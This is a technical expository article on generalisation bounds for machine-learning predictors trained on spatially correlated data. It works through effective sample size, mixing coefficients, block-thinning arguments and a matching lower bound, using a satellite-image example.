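# Generalisation bounds for predictors trained on spatially dependent data

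## Prediction risk, random fields and what correlation changes

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much larger a predictor's error could be on new data than on the observations used to fit it. The limit holds with high probability. The classical bounds in statistical learning theory assume that the observations are independent draws from a single probability distribution.

Data collected over space are rarely independent. Neighbouring pixels in a satellite image usually show the same field or stand of trees, and two soil samples taken a metre apart have much the same composition. A million such measurements can hold as little information about an average as a few hundred independent ones, so a bound that counts all million as independent is far too optimistic. Researchers have adapted the theory to dependent data in several ways, which differ in their assumptions and sometimes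 in how they define prediction error. These approaches share a few definitions and one calculation.

### Risk, and the bound for independent data

A predictor f turns an input X, such as the brightness of a pixel in several spectral bands, into a guess at an outcome Y, such as the type of land cover. A loss function scores the guess. The loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one in classification, and the squared error for a continuous quantity. The *risk* R(f) is the predictor's expected loss on data drawn from the distribution of interest. The analyst cannot observe the risk directly but can compute the *empirical risk* R̂(f), the average loss over the N training observations.

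*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) chooses the predictor f̂ with the smallest estimated risk on the training data from some class of predictors. If f\* is the predictor in that class with the smallest true risk, the difference R(f̂) − R(f\*) is the *excess risk*, which arises because the training sample is finite. To build a *plug-in rule*, the analyst derives the formula for the optimal predictor and replaces the unknown quantities in it with estimates. The two approaches sometimes coincide. In *A Statistical Learning View of Simple Kriging*, Siviero, Chautru and Clémençon (2022) study Kriging, the linear prediction of a field at unobserved locations with weights computed from its covariances. They show that the plug-in rule also minimises an estimate of the risk, though they compute that estimate from estimated covariances rather than by averaging losses.

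The bound for independent data takes only a few lines. Suppose that all losses lie between 0 and 1, fix one predictor f before looking at the data, and write Lᵢ for its loss on observation i. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P( R̂(f) − R(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−λNε) · E[ exp( λ Σᵢ (Lᵢ − R(f)) ) ].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the observations are independent, the expectation of that product equals the product of the expectations, and a standard lemma bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side exp(−2Nε²). The same argument covers deviations in the other direction, so

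P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality, the best-known example of a *concentration inequality*, which bounds the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean.

ERM does not fix its predictor in advance. It picks whichever one looks best on this particular sample, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. For a class of M predictors the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of M events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, here 2M exp(−2Nε²). Setting that sum equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

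|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( log(2M/δ) / (2N) ).

If ε is the right-hand side, then R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f\*) + ε ≤ R(f\*) + 2ε, so the excess risk is at most 2ε. With a thousand candidate predictors, 95% confidence and a million independent observations, ε is 0.0023, or about a quarter of a percentage point of classification error.

Most useful classes are infinite, so a bound based on the number of predictors does not work for them. The usual replacement for that number is the *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3. They can split three points that are not on one line in all eight ways, but no line can separate the corners of a square when only diagonally opposite corners share a label. A class with VC dimension d produces at most (eN/d)^d different labellings of N points when N ≥ d, so the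 number of labellings grows only polynomially with N. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (Young, 2026) gives a version of the resulting bound for remote sensing readers, in which the gap is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/N). At a fixed confidence level, this is of order √(d/N), so quadrupling the sample size halves the bound.

The finite-class derivation used independence only in the concentration step, to replace the expectation of a product with a product of expectations. The union bound holds for dependent events too, and the step from a uniform gap to excess risk is algebra. Young likewise identifies concentration as the step that spatial correlation breaks. Proofs for infinite classes also use independence when they swap training points with points from an imaginary second sample, but replacing the dependent observations with independent ones repairs both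 steps and weakens the bound by a known amount. A theory for spatial data therefore needs a new concentration inequality, presumably with something smaller than N in the exponent.

### Random fields

A *random field* is a collection of random variables, one for each location in a region or on a grid. A *realisation* is one draw of the field, with a value at every location. Spatial data usually come from a single realisation, and often from only part of it. For example, Floch's *Geostatistics*, a handbook chapter from the French statistical institute INSEE, uses rainfall readings from 467 Swiss weather stations on 8 May 1986. All the readings come from one day's rainfall, and in that sense they are a sample of size one. Floch adds that the randomness is in the model, not in the rain. The analyst chooses to treat the observed map as one draw from a population of possible maps because this makes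 probability calculations possible.

*Stationarity* allows one map to stand in for many, because it makes different parts of the map repeated, though dependent, observations of the same process. A field is strictly stationary if the joint law of its values at any set of locations stays the same when all the locations shift together. Weak, or second-order, stationarity requires this only of the mean and covariance. The two are equivalent for Gaussian fields, whose mean and covariance determine the whole law. Stationarity also makes the expected loss of a fixed predictor the same at every location, so the average loss over the map is still an unbiased estimate of the risk, although correlation makes it less precise than an average over the same number of independent pixels. Floch warns that even weak stationarity is often too strong an assumption in practice, because the mean drifts across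 the area of interest.

In a weakly stationary field, the covariance between two values depends only on the displacement between their locations. If it depends only on the distance, the field is *isotropic*, and its *covariance function* c(h) gives the covariance between values a distance h apart. Not every decreasing function is a valid covariance function, because any weighted sum of field values must have a non-negative variance. Analysts therefore mostly choose from families known to satisfy this condition, commonly the exponential family, c(h) = σ² exp(−h/r).

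Geostatisticians often work with the *semi-variogram* γ(h), half the expected squared difference between values a distance h apart. For a stationary field, expanding the square gives

γ(h) = ½ (c(0) + c(0) − 2c(h)) = c(0) − c(h).

The semivariogram γ(h) contains the same information as the covariance function. It starts at zero and rises to a plateau as correlation fades. Its practical advantage is that one can estimate it without knowing the mean, which cancels in the difference between values at two locations.

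The *correlation range* r is the distance scale over which correlation fades, but conventions for it differ. In the spherical model, correlation is exactly zero beyond r. In the exponential model, correlation is still 37% at r and never reaches zero, though it falls to 5% at about 3r, which *Some Theory for the Analysis of Random Fields* gives as the "practical range". Because information in the plane scales with the square of the range, mistaking a practical range for a scale parameter makes the estimate of information wrong by a factor of about nine.

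### What a million correlated pixels are worth

Take a square image of n × n pixels, N = n² in all, with spacing 1, variance σ² and correlation exp(−h/r), and ask how precisely the average pixel value estimates the mean of the field. With ρᵢⱼ for the correlation between pixels i and j,

Var(average) = (σ²/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

For independent pixels only the N terms with i = j survive, and the variance is σ²/N. The *effective sample size* is the number of uncorrelated observations that would give the same precision as the correlated sample, as *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) defines it. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the variance above gives

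N_eff = N² / Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

Alegría, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data*, credit this formula to the geographer Daniel Griffith and check its extremes. N_eff is 1 under perfect positive correlation and N under independence, and it can exceed N when correlation is negative.

For the exponential model the double sum is easy to approximate. Consider one pixel far from the border and add up its correlations with all the others. A thin ring of radius h and width dh around it contains about 2πh dh pixels, each with correlation exp(−h/r), so the sum is close to

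∫₀^∞ 2πh exp(−h/r) dh = 2πr².

Each of the n² pixels contributes roughly this amount. The double sum is therefore about n² · 2πr², and

N_eff ≈ n⁴ / (n² · 2πr²) = n² / (2πr²).

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same expression for a monitored area A, with A in place of n². For an image with n = 1,000 and r = 20, 2πr² is about 2,513 and N_eff is about 398, so the million pixels are equivalent to roughly 400 independent ones. Pixels near the border have fewer correlated neighbours, but allowing for this raises N_eff only to about 420.

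One can think of each patch of 50 × 50 pixels as a single observation. The side of that patch, √(2π)·r, is what geostatisticians call the *integral range*; *Radial Covariance Functions Motivated by Spatial Random Field Models with Local Interactions* (2014) computes it for several other covariance families. The standard error of the average is about 0.05σ. Assuming independence would give 0.001σ, making the confidence interval fifty times too narrow. As the range grows, the effective number of observations falls faster in the plane than along a line. In a single row of pixels the correlations sum to about 2r, so a row of 1,000 with r = 20 is equivalent to 25 independent observations. Doubling the range halves that number, whereas in the image it reduces the number from 400 to 100.

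The variance calculation does not by itself justify putting 400 in place of N in the bound for a thousand predictors, which would raise the guaranteed gap from 0.0023 to 0.115. The calculation concerns the average of the field, while a generalisation bound concerns the average of the losses, and losses can decorrelate at a different rate. Young points out that losses may well decorrelate faster than the image features. In a Gaussian field, for example, the correlation between the squares of two values is the square of their correlation, exp(−2h/r), which sums to πr²/2, a quarter of the sum for the values themselves. The same image is therefore worth about 1,600 observations for estimating the variance of the field (with its mean known). An image's effective sample size depends on the statistic being estimated.

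A bound on the variance also gives a much weaker guarantee than a concentration inequality. Suppose that the losses of every predictor had an effective sample size of 400. Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance, would bound the gap for one fixed predictor by about 0.11 with 95% confidence. Over a thousand predictors, the union bound multiplies the failure probability by a thousand, and the guaranteed gap becomes 3.5, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Hoeffding's inequality remains useful after the same union bound because its probabilities fall exponentially, so the number of predictors enters only through its logarithm. Much of the work on dependent data goes into recovering that exponential decay.

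### Two ways to collect more data, two things to predict

A spatial dataset can grow in two ways. In *growing-domain sampling* the region expands while the spacing between observations stays fixed, and in *in-fill sampling* the region stays fixed while the observations get closer together. If the image above grows to 2,000 × 2,000 pixels by covering four times the ground, r is still 20 pixels and N_eff rises to about 1,600. If a sharper sensor photographs the same ground at 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, the correlation range is the same in metres but spans 40 pixels, and N_eff stays at 398. N_eff doesn't depend on the number of pixels because it equals the area divided by 2π times the squared range, both of which can be measured in metres.

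Natoli, White and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Model Estimators and Consistency under an Infill Asymptotic Domain*, work through an exact one-dimensional case. They place N evenly spaced observations on an interval of length 1, with unit variance and correlation exp(−λh), and use the best linear unbiased estimator of the mean, which beats the plain average. Its variance is

(1 + ρ) / (N(1 − ρ) + 2ρ), with ρ = exp(−λ/(N − 1)).

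For λ = 10 the variance is 0.336 with three observations, 0.180 with ten and 0.167 with fifty. As N grows it approaches 2/(λ + 2), or one sixth, so infinitely many observations on this interval give the same variance as six independent ones. The variance of an estimated regression slope has a similar lower limit. Natoli and colleagues conclude that beyond some sample size further measurements are hardly worth their cost, which is right for the quantities they study.

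More generally, estimators that are consistent (they converge to the truth) under growing-domain sampling may not be under in-fill sampling, as *Inverse regression for spatially distributed functional data* (2024) notes before adopting a scheme that combines the two. Wang and Ghosh (2026) say in *Nonparametric Estimation of Isotropic Covariance Function* that in-fill sampling determines only some components of the covariance parameters, so they prove their consistency theorem only for growing domains. Siviero and colleagues nevertheless derive their Kriging bound for in-fill sampling, using an ever finer grid on the unit square, with an excess risk that shrinks like 1/√N. This seems to conflict with the floor that Natoli and colleagues found, but whether the two results are compatible depends on what one assumes about the covariance as the grid gets finer.

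In the definition of risk, "the law of interest" can refer to two prediction problems. The analyst may want to predict the rest of the same realisation, in which case the relevant risk is the expected loss at the unobserved sites *given* the observed values. Floch's rainfall data, from a single day, are set up for this, with 100 stations for fitting and the remaining 367 for checking the interpolated map. Or the analyst may want to predict a new realisation. Siviero and colleagues estimate the covariance from one draw of the field, then predict an independent draw from a handful of its values. In their test on French temperatures, they used the covariance estimated from each summer day of 2004, with readings at ten sites, to fill in the map for the same date in 2005. Young's risk is also an expectation over new draws, and his simulations measure it on newly generated images.

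Correlation helps with prediction in the same image but hurts with prediction in a new one. In the same image, one can predict a pixel by copying the nearest observed value. If that value is at distance h, the expected squared error is 2γ(h), which for r = 20 and h = 1 is about 0.1σ², a tenth of the error from guessing the mean. A finer grid drives this error to zero if the field is continuous and the measurements carry no noise. It does not improve the estimate of the field's mean, for which the grid is still worth about 400 independent observations. Only what the analyst has learned about the field's law carries over to a new image, so dense sampling can greatly reduce the error in the observed image while doing little for prediction in a new one.

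A bound with a rate requires some quantitative assumption about dependence. Shalizi's annotated bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009) cites a theorem of Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel for ergodic processes (those whose long-run averages settle at their expected values). A finite VC dimension guarantees that empirical risks converge for every such process, but the convergence may be arbitrarily slow. Four approaches supply the missing assumption. Young keeps only sites far enough apart to be almost independent and applies the classical bound to this smaller sample. This requires stationarity and rapidly decaying mixing coefficients, which measure how far two separated parts of the field are from independence. Siviero and colleagues model the covariance, and need a stationary, isotropic Gaussian field, observed on a regular grid, whose correlation vanishes beyond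 a known distance. A third group of results does not require decay with distance as such, but limits total dependence by capping either how many other observations each one depends on or how strongly all the others together can influence it. The last approach puts the observations in order and compares each loss with its expectation given the earlier observations. Those differences concentrate around zero however strong the dependence, but the analyst needs a sensible order, and the guarantee applies to risk conditional on the past, which can differ from R(f).

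## Thinning the sample to nearly independent sites

Keeping only widely separated sites is the simplest of the four approaches. The case for it is strong because dependence already counts as a loss of sample size in the variance calculation, and existing learning theory can still be used after thinning. A theorem about N independent observations becomes one about m nearly independent sites, plus a small probability that the approximation fails. In *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples*, Barrera and Gobet (2021) extend their earlier results for independent data in this way and keep the fast error rate for squared loss, roughly log N/N.

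The discount also doesn't depend on the classifier. In Young's bound, the image size and the correlation range determine m, and the class of predictors affects the bound only through its VC dimension. An analyst could therefore calculate the discount for an image before choosing a model. Young also proves that, for the least favourable fields, no learning algorithm can avoid a discount of this order, up to logarithmic factors.

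### Three measures of dependence

To define the mixing coefficients for two sets of sites, let A be an event that depends only on the values in the first set, and B an event that depends only on the values in the second. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions*, gives these definitions of the three coefficients that matter here:

α = sup |P(A ∩ B) − P(A)P(B)|

β = sup ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |P(Aᵢ ∩ Bⱼ) − P(Aᵢ)P(Bⱼ)|

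φ = sup |P(B | A) − P(B)|

The suprema for α and φ run over all such events (with P(A) > 0 for φ). For β, the supremum runs over all ways of dividing the possible outcomes in the first set into finitely many events Aᵢ and those in the second set into finitely many events Bⱼ. This makes β the *total variation distance* between the joint law of the two sets and the law they would have if they were independent, which is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under the two laws. All three coefficients are zero exactly when the sets are independent, and 2α ≤ β ≤ φ. A process is α-, β- or φ-mixing if the corresponding coefficient tends to zero as the sets move apart.

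For two fair coins with correlation ρ > 0, the probability of two heads is (1 + ρ)/4, so α = ρ/4 and β = φ = ρ/2. For two normal variables with any non-zero correlation, φ = 1. If the correlation is positive and the first variable is extremely large, the second is almost certain to take a large value that would otherwise be very unlikely. φ is therefore useless for most Gaussian models. Bradley reports that a stationary Gaussian sequence is φ-mixing only if observations more than some fixed number of steps apart are exactly independent.

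The thinning argument uses β because of Berbee's lemma. If V and W have coefficient β, one can construct a copy W\* that has the same law as W, is independent of V, and equals W except with probability β. When β is small, a proof can therefore replace dependent observations with independent ones that are nearly always identical to them, which a small α does not allow. For this reason, *Nonparametric Regression for Locally Stationary Random Fields Under Stochastic Sampling Design* (Kurisu, 2020) assumes β-mixing for its uniform error bounds, although α-mixing is enough for its central limit theorems.

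### Yu's blocks

In 1994, the statistician Bin Yu bounded the error from treating separated blocks of a dependent sequence as independent, building on an older blocking idea of Sergei Bernstein. Yu divided a stationary sequence of 2aμ observations into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a and kept only the odd-numbered blocks, so that at least a observations separate any two of them. Yu then replaced these with blocks that are independent of one another but each have the same distribution as the original, and showed that this changes the probability of any event involving the odd blocks by at most (μ − 1)β(a). Here β(a) is the β-mixing coefficient between the past and the future of the sequence across a gap of a steps.

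Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, turn this into a generalisation bound. They apply McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that no single observation can change by much, to the largest gap between risk and empirical risk on the independent blocks. The even blocks obey the same bound. The largest gap on the whole sequence is at most the average of the largest gaps on the two halves, so it can exceed ε only if one of the halves does. This step doubles the failure probability and brings the discarded half of the data back. For losses between 0 and 1, every predictor in the class then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

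R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 𝓡(μ) + √( log(2/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

𝓡(μ) is the *Rademacher complexity* of the losses, which measures how closely they can match random signs on μ independent points. An analyst can estimate it from the data, whereas the VC dimension describes the worst case. The sequence has 2aμ observations, but the bound depends on them only through μ. Longer blocks reduce μ, while shorter blocks raise β(a), and the bound fails once δ′ is no longer positive.

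### The same argument for an image

Young applies the method to a strictly stationary field on an n × n image. He keeps square blocks of a × a pixels and discards strips of width g between them. One block and its gap take up a + g pixels in each direction, so m = ⌊n/(a + g)⌋² blocks fit in the image. Their average loss is still an unbiased estimate of the risk.

Next comes the coupling. Number the blocks in any order and compare their joint law with the law of m independent blocks. Given the earlier blocks, the law of the k-th differs from its unconditional law by at most β(g) on average, because every earlier block lies at least g pixels away. Making the blocks independent one at a time takes m − 1 such steps, so the total variation distance is at most (m − 1)β(g). The classical VC bound applies to the m independent surrogates. Adding the coupling error gives

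P( sup |R(f) − R̂ₘ(f)| > ε ) ≤ 8(4em/d′)^d′ · exp(−mε²/32) + (m − 1)β(g),

where the supremum is over the class, R̂ₘ is the average loss over the retained blocks and d′ measures the capacity of the block-averaged losses.

Young then assumes that β(g) ≤ c₀ exp(−c₁g/r) for some constants c₀ and c₁, and allots half of the permitted failure probability δ to the coupling. The condition (m − 1)β(g) ≤ δ/2 holds if

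g ≥ (r/c₁) log(2c₀m/δ).

The gap is therefore a multiple of the correlation range that grows with the logarithm of m. With this choice the difference between risk and empirical risk is at most of order

(r log(n/δ)/n) · √(d log n),

where d is the VC dimension of the class. This corresponds to an effective sample size of order n²/(r² log² n).

The best block size in this proof is a single pixel. Averaging over a larger block reduces the variance of its loss, but fewer large blocks fit into the image, and they have more capacity. For single pixels d′ = d, while Young's limit on d′ for a × a blocks is 2d log₂(ea²), about 16d when a = 10.

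This conclusion depends on the concentration inequality. Young uses one that depends on the range of a block's average loss but not on its variance, so the bound doesn't improve when averaging within a block reduces the variance. Kurisu combines Yu's coupling with Bernstein's inequality, which does use the variance, and for a fixed predictor this can make large blocks preferable. If the blocks are many times wider than the gaps, almost no pixels are lost, and the average over the blocks has nearly the same variance as the average over the whole image. The logarithms then disappear from the leading term of the bound. But the image must also be far wider than the blocks, and few images are that large relative to their correlation range.

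### What the logarithms cost

Take the image with n = 1,000 and r = 20, suppose that β(g) = exp(−g/r), and allow a coupling error of 0.025. The condition on the gap is

g ≥ 20 log(40(m − 1)).

For m = 36 the right-hand side is 144.9, so the retained pixels can be spaced 146 apart. Six such steps fit along each side, so 36 of the million pixels remain, as m = 36 requires. Pixels at the far edge need no gap beyond them, so a seventh row and column would just fit, even with slightly wider spacing, but Young's count omits them.

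If one drops the logarithms, as Young does when he states the rate as n²/r², the same image has 2,500 effective observations, about 70 times as many as with them. With the logarithms, the gap between sites is more than seven times the correlation range, and this ratio is squared because the sites must be that far apart in both directions. This accounts for a factor of 52, and rounding down to whole rows and columns accounts for the rest. Even 2,500 is too high, because it omits the factor of 2π that reduced the effective sample size for the mean to about 400.

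With a thousand candidate predictors, Hoeffding's inequality on the 36 surrogates and a failure probability of 0.025 guarantee a difference of at most

√( log(2,000/0.025) / 72 ) ≈ 0.40.

With 2,500 sites it would be 0.05. A guarantee that a classifier with 10% error on the thinned sample has at most 50% error in general is of little use. Young's VC bound is even weaker for the thinned sample, because its first term exceeds 1 for every ε up to 1, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Young describes his constants as unoptimised and says the value of the result lies in how the effective sample size scales.

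The logarithm keeps growing with the image. If n rises to 10,000 with r still 20, n²/r² grows a hundredfold to 250,000, but m grows only to 1,936, so the loss rises to a factor of about 130. Greater confidence also reduces m. For independent data, δ enters only through a logarithm inside the square root, but here it also affects the spacing. In the smaller image, cutting the coupling error from 0.025 to 0.001 reduces m from 36 to 16.

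If dependence decays more slowly than exponentially, thinning reduces the sample size by more than a logarithmic factor. Suppose β(g) falls like (r/g)². With m about (n/g)², the smallest gap that satisfies m(r/g)² ≤ δ/2 is proportional to √(nr) for a fixed δ. The number of sites is then proportional to n/r, so it grows with the width of the image instead of its area.

### From the thinned grid to every pixel

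Young's theorem concerns the error on the retained pixels and holds for every predictor in the class at once. It therefore covers a classifier trained on the whole image, provided the analyst measures the classifier's error on the thinned grid. An excess-risk guarantee for ordinary ERM needs more than this theorem, because ERM minimises the average loss over all the pixels, not only the retained ones.

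Shifting the grid fills this gap. Let p = g + 1 be the spacing, and sort the pixels into p² grids by the remainders of their row and column numbers on division by p. Each grid is a thinned sample, and the empirical risk of the full image is a weighted average of the grids' empirical risks. Barrera and Gobet prove that, for partitions of this kind, if the largest difference on the full sample is at least t, then it is at least t on at least one part. The failure probability for the image is therefore at most the sum of the failure probabilities for the grids.

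A spacing of 146 pixels gives 21,316 grids, so this union bound is wasteful. Keeping the coupling error across all of them below 0.025 requires a gap of about 350 pixels, which leaves some grids with only four sites.

A better argument uses Barrera and Gobet's coupling, which gives each observation a replacement with the same distribution. The replacements within any one grid are independent, and each differs from the original observation with probability at most β(g).

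Fix a predictor f with losses between 0 and 1, and let R̂\*(f) be its average loss over the replacements for all pixels. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. If every grid has at least m sites, then

E[ exp(λ(R̂\*(f) − R(f))) ] ≤ weighted averageⱼ E[ exp(λ(R̂ⱼ\*(f) − R(f))) ] ≤ exp(λ²/(8m)),

where R̂ⱼ\*(f) is the average over grid j. This is the inequality that leads to Hoeffding's bound for m independent observations. It now holds for the whole image, with no union bound over the grids, however strongly the grids depend on one another.

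R̂(f), computed on the data, and R̂\*(f), computed on the replacements, differ by at most the fraction of pixels that differ from their replacements, for all predictors at once. The expected fraction is at most β(g), so by Markov's inequality the fraction exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 100β(g). Setting 100β(g) to 0.025 gives a gap of 166 pixels and at least 25 sites on each grid. For a thousand predictors, the guaranteed difference is 0.475 + 0.01, or about 0.49.

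Averaging over a million pixels thus gives a slightly weaker guarantee than averaging over 36. The full average may well be more accurate, but the proof allows for the estimates from all the grids being wrong at the same time.

### Bradley's theorem

The calculations above take it for granted that β(g) falls as the gap widens. In the plane, whether it does depends on how many sites the two sets may contain. Young defines β(g) as a supremum over *all* pairs of finite sets at least g apart, with no limit on their size. (His definition also allows for an unknown alignment between the scene and the pixel grid, but this matters only for his lower bound.)

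Kurisu states a theorem that Richard Bradley proved in 1989 about strictly stationary fields in the plane that are mixing in the weak sense that distant events become independent. For such a field, the largest β between two half-planes whose parallel borders are at least a distance a apart is always either 0 or 1. If it tends to zero as a grows, it must equal zero beyond some distance, and the half-planes are then exactly independent. Bradley's survey adds that similar results hold for fields on a grid. Restricting the definition to finite sets doesn't avoid this, because the coefficient for two half-planes is the limit of the coefficients for larger and larger finite parts of them.

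Weak dependence adds up along a border. Suppose that two sites, one on each side of the gap, behave like fair coins with correlation 0.05. For this pair, β is 0.025. Now suppose there are 10,000 such pairs along the border, spaced far enough apart to be practically independent of one another. The coins in a pair agree with probability 0.525, so the expected number of agreements is 5,250, compared with 5,000 if the two sides were independent. The standard deviation is about 50 in both cases, so a cut-off at 5,125 distinguishes them with less than 1% error either way. The coefficient β between the two sets of 10,000 sites is therefore at least 0.98, even though the gap is no narrower. With enough such pairs, β approaches 1 however weak the dependence within each pair.

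The coefficient α, by contrast, stays below 0.0125 here however many pairs there are, because results in Bradley's survey show that α for independent pairs is at most a quarter of the largest correlation obtainable within any one pair. So α can be uniformly bounded even when dependence never quite vanishes, but it doesn't provide the coupling.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in time series, because the past and the future of a sequence meet at only one place. In a Markov chain, as Barrera and Gobet note, the coefficient between the whole past and a later observation reduces to one between two single observations. In the plane, the border between two sets can be arbitrarily long. The problem also arises for a stationary sequence if the two sets may interlace, with stretches of one lying between stretches of the other. Bradley's survey shows that the unrestricted β then tends to zero only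 for sequences that are exactly independent beyond some lag. The usual assumption about β does not extend directly from sequences to images, although Young's telescoping step does.

This excludes ordinary Gaussian fields. Under the exponential model, the correlation never reaches zero, so Young's coefficient equals 1 at every distance. His paper gives this model as an example of exponentially decaying β(g), which is wrong under his definition. A Gaussian field with spherical covariance qualifies because its correlation does reach zero.

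For the stationary fields that do qualify, the gap need not depend on n or δ, so the theorem's logarithms are unnecessary. If β(g) ≤ c₀ exp(−c₁g/r), the coefficient between half-planes must be zero once this bound falls below 1, which happens when g > (r/c₁) log c₀. The retained pixels are then exactly independent, since horizontal strips separate the rows and vertical strips separate the pixels within a row. In the worked example c₀ = 1, so the bound exp(−g/20) is less than 1 at every positive distance, and under the unrestricted definition even adjacent pixels would be independent. The example makes sense only if β(g) refers to sets of limited size.

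### Limiting the size of the sets

Limiting the size of at least one set avoids this difficulty, a practice Bradley traces to a 1968 paper by Roland Dobrushin. *Change-Point Detection and Bootstrap for Hilbert Space Valued Random Fields* (Bucchia and Wendler, 2015), for instance, uses a coefficient for pairs of sets in which one has at most k sites and the other at most m. Kurisu limits the volume of each set to b and assumes that the coefficient at distance a is at most β₁(a)g₁(b), where β₁(a) tends to zero as a increases and g₁(b) may grow without limit as b increases.

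Such a condition is enough for Young's proof because, with single-pixel blocks, each step compares one site with at most m − 1 earlier ones, never two large sets. In Barrera and Gobet's version of the coupling, the probability that the k-th observation differs from its replacement is exactly the β coefficient between that observation and the k − 1 before it.

Suppose, then, that the coefficient between one site and k others at least g away is at most c₀k^q exp(−c₁g/r), for some power q. Adding up the m − 1 steps gives a total coupling error of at most c₀m^(q+1) exp(−c₁g/r), and this is below δ/2 if

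g ≥ (r/c₁) log(2c₀m^(q+1)/δ).

The power of m becomes a factor in front of the logarithm, so the required gap is at most q + 1 times the original. The effective sample size is still of order n²/(r² log² n), with a smaller constant. If the coefficient in the worked example grows in proportion to k, the number of retained sites falls from 36 to 25. But if the coefficient grew exponentially in k, the gap would have to increase in proportion to m, and only about (n/r)^(2/3) sites would remain.

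For Gaussian fields, one can bound the coupling error using the correlation matrix C of the retained sites. The relative entropy of their joint law with respect to the law of independent sites is −½ log det C. When the correlations are small, this is close to half the sum of ρᵢⱼ² over all pairs of sites. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two laws is at most the square root of half the relative entropy.

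In the example image, a 9 × 9 grid with a spacing of 111 pixels has 144 pairs of adjacent sites. Under the exponential model, each pair has correlation exp(−5.55), or about 0.004, and more distant pairs contribute almost nothing. The relative entropy is about 0.0011 and the distance at most 0.023, within the allowance of 0.025. The image therefore supports 81 nearly independent sites, more than twice the number in the original calculation. This result assumes one spectral band and label noise that is independent from site to site. With six independent bands, as in Young's simulations, the relative entropy for a given grid is six times as large, and a 7 × 7 grid meets the allowance. The spacing still has to grow with the logarithm of m, because the correlations never vanish. Young's rate, including the logarithms, thus holds for the exponential Gaussian model, though not by the argument he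 gives.

There is no such formula for non-Gaussian fields in general. Kurisu notes that a given field's mixing coefficients are hard to compute, and that most papers assume conditions that are difficult to check outside a few special classes. He instead approximates the field by one that is exactly independent beyond a slowly growing distance. This works for a wide class of moving averages of random noise, including non-Gaussian ones, because cutting off the distant noise changes each value very little. His results are for kernel regression. A classification bound would need a further assumption, because a very small change in a pixel's value can move it across the decision boundary and change its loss from 0 to 1.

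## The effective sample size of an image: limits and measurements

To prove that no learning algorithm can always avoid the discount for spatial correlation, Young builds a scene whose extra pixels are exact copies.

### A scene made of copies

If a class has VC dimension d, there are d feature vectors z₁, …, z_d that it can label in every possible way. Young divides the plane into patches of r × r pixels, draws one of these vectors at random for each patch, and assigns it to every pixel in the patch. The correct label of zⱼ is a bit cⱼ that the learner doesn't know. With probability η, slightly under one half, the whole patch gets the wrong label. Each patch is a single labelled example repeated r² times. An n × n image with n = 1,000 and r = 20 has 2,500 patches.

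If the patches had fixed positions, the field would not be stationary, because neighbouring pixels would always match inside a patch but not across a border. Young therefore shifts the whole grid by a random offset. The offset creates dependence at every distance, because the borders in one corner determine the borders everywhere else, so his definition of mixing conditions on the offset. Given the offset, sets of pixels at least r apart share no patch and are exactly independent. The proof also reveals the offset to the learner, which can only make the task easier.

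The learner now has to guess d bits. *Assouad's lemma* bounds the total loss from wrong guesses by treating the bits one at a time. With the other bits fixed, the two values of cⱼ give two possible laws for the data. If the total variation distance between these laws is t, any guess of cⱼ is wrong with probability at least (1 − t)/2, averaged over the two values.

Write η = ½ − γ and let N be the number of patches. A wrong guess about cⱼ adds 2γ/d to the risk, because a new pixel has feature zⱼ with probability 1/d. About N/d patches show zⱼ, and each says little about cⱼ, because its label is nearly a fair coin toss. Young bounds the average distance between the two laws by √(17γ²N/(2d)). Choosing γ = (1/6)√(d/N) makes this 0.49, so each guess is wrong with probability at least a quarter. The d bits together cost at least d · ¼ · 2γ/d = γ/2. For every learning algorithm, then, some choice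 of bits gives an expected excess risk of at least

(1/12) √(d/N) ≈ r√d / (12n).

The theorem requires n ≥ 2r√d. In the example image with d = 10, the bound is 0.0053, compared with 0.00026 for a million independent pixels. The offset usually leaves partial patches at the edges, which Young doesn't count. They lower the bound here by about 2%. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound has the same rate as Young's upper bound.

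The scene is unusual in that even the best classifier is wrong on 49% of the pixels, since γ is only 0.0105 for d = 10 and N = 2,500. It is also unusual in that the label noise is copied across each patch along with the features. If every pixel had its own noise, each zⱼ would come with about 100,000 independent labels, and a majority vote would almost certainly find all ten bits. Young assumes conditionally independent label noise, but his worst case violates this assumption. With independent noise, the training error of a fixed classifier would still fluctuate, because it depends on how many of the 2,500 patches contain the vectors that the classifier gets wrong. The discount can therefore apply to the gap between training error and risk without applying to excess risk.

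### Elongated patches and mixed scenes

Correlation often extends further in one direction than in another, for example along a ridge or a coast. Suppose it equals exp(−√(h₁²/r₁² + h₂²/r₂²)) for a displacement (h₁, h₂). Rescaling the axes turns this into the isotropic case, and the sum of the correlations around a pixel becomes 2πr₁r₂ instead of 2πr². Young's bounds change in the same way. He thins the image at different spacings in the two directions, uses r₁ × r₂ patches for the lower bound, and obtains an effective sample size of order n²/(r₁r₂). With ranges of 50 and 10 pixels, this is n²/500. Using the longer range in both directions would give n²/2,500, which is 80% smaller.

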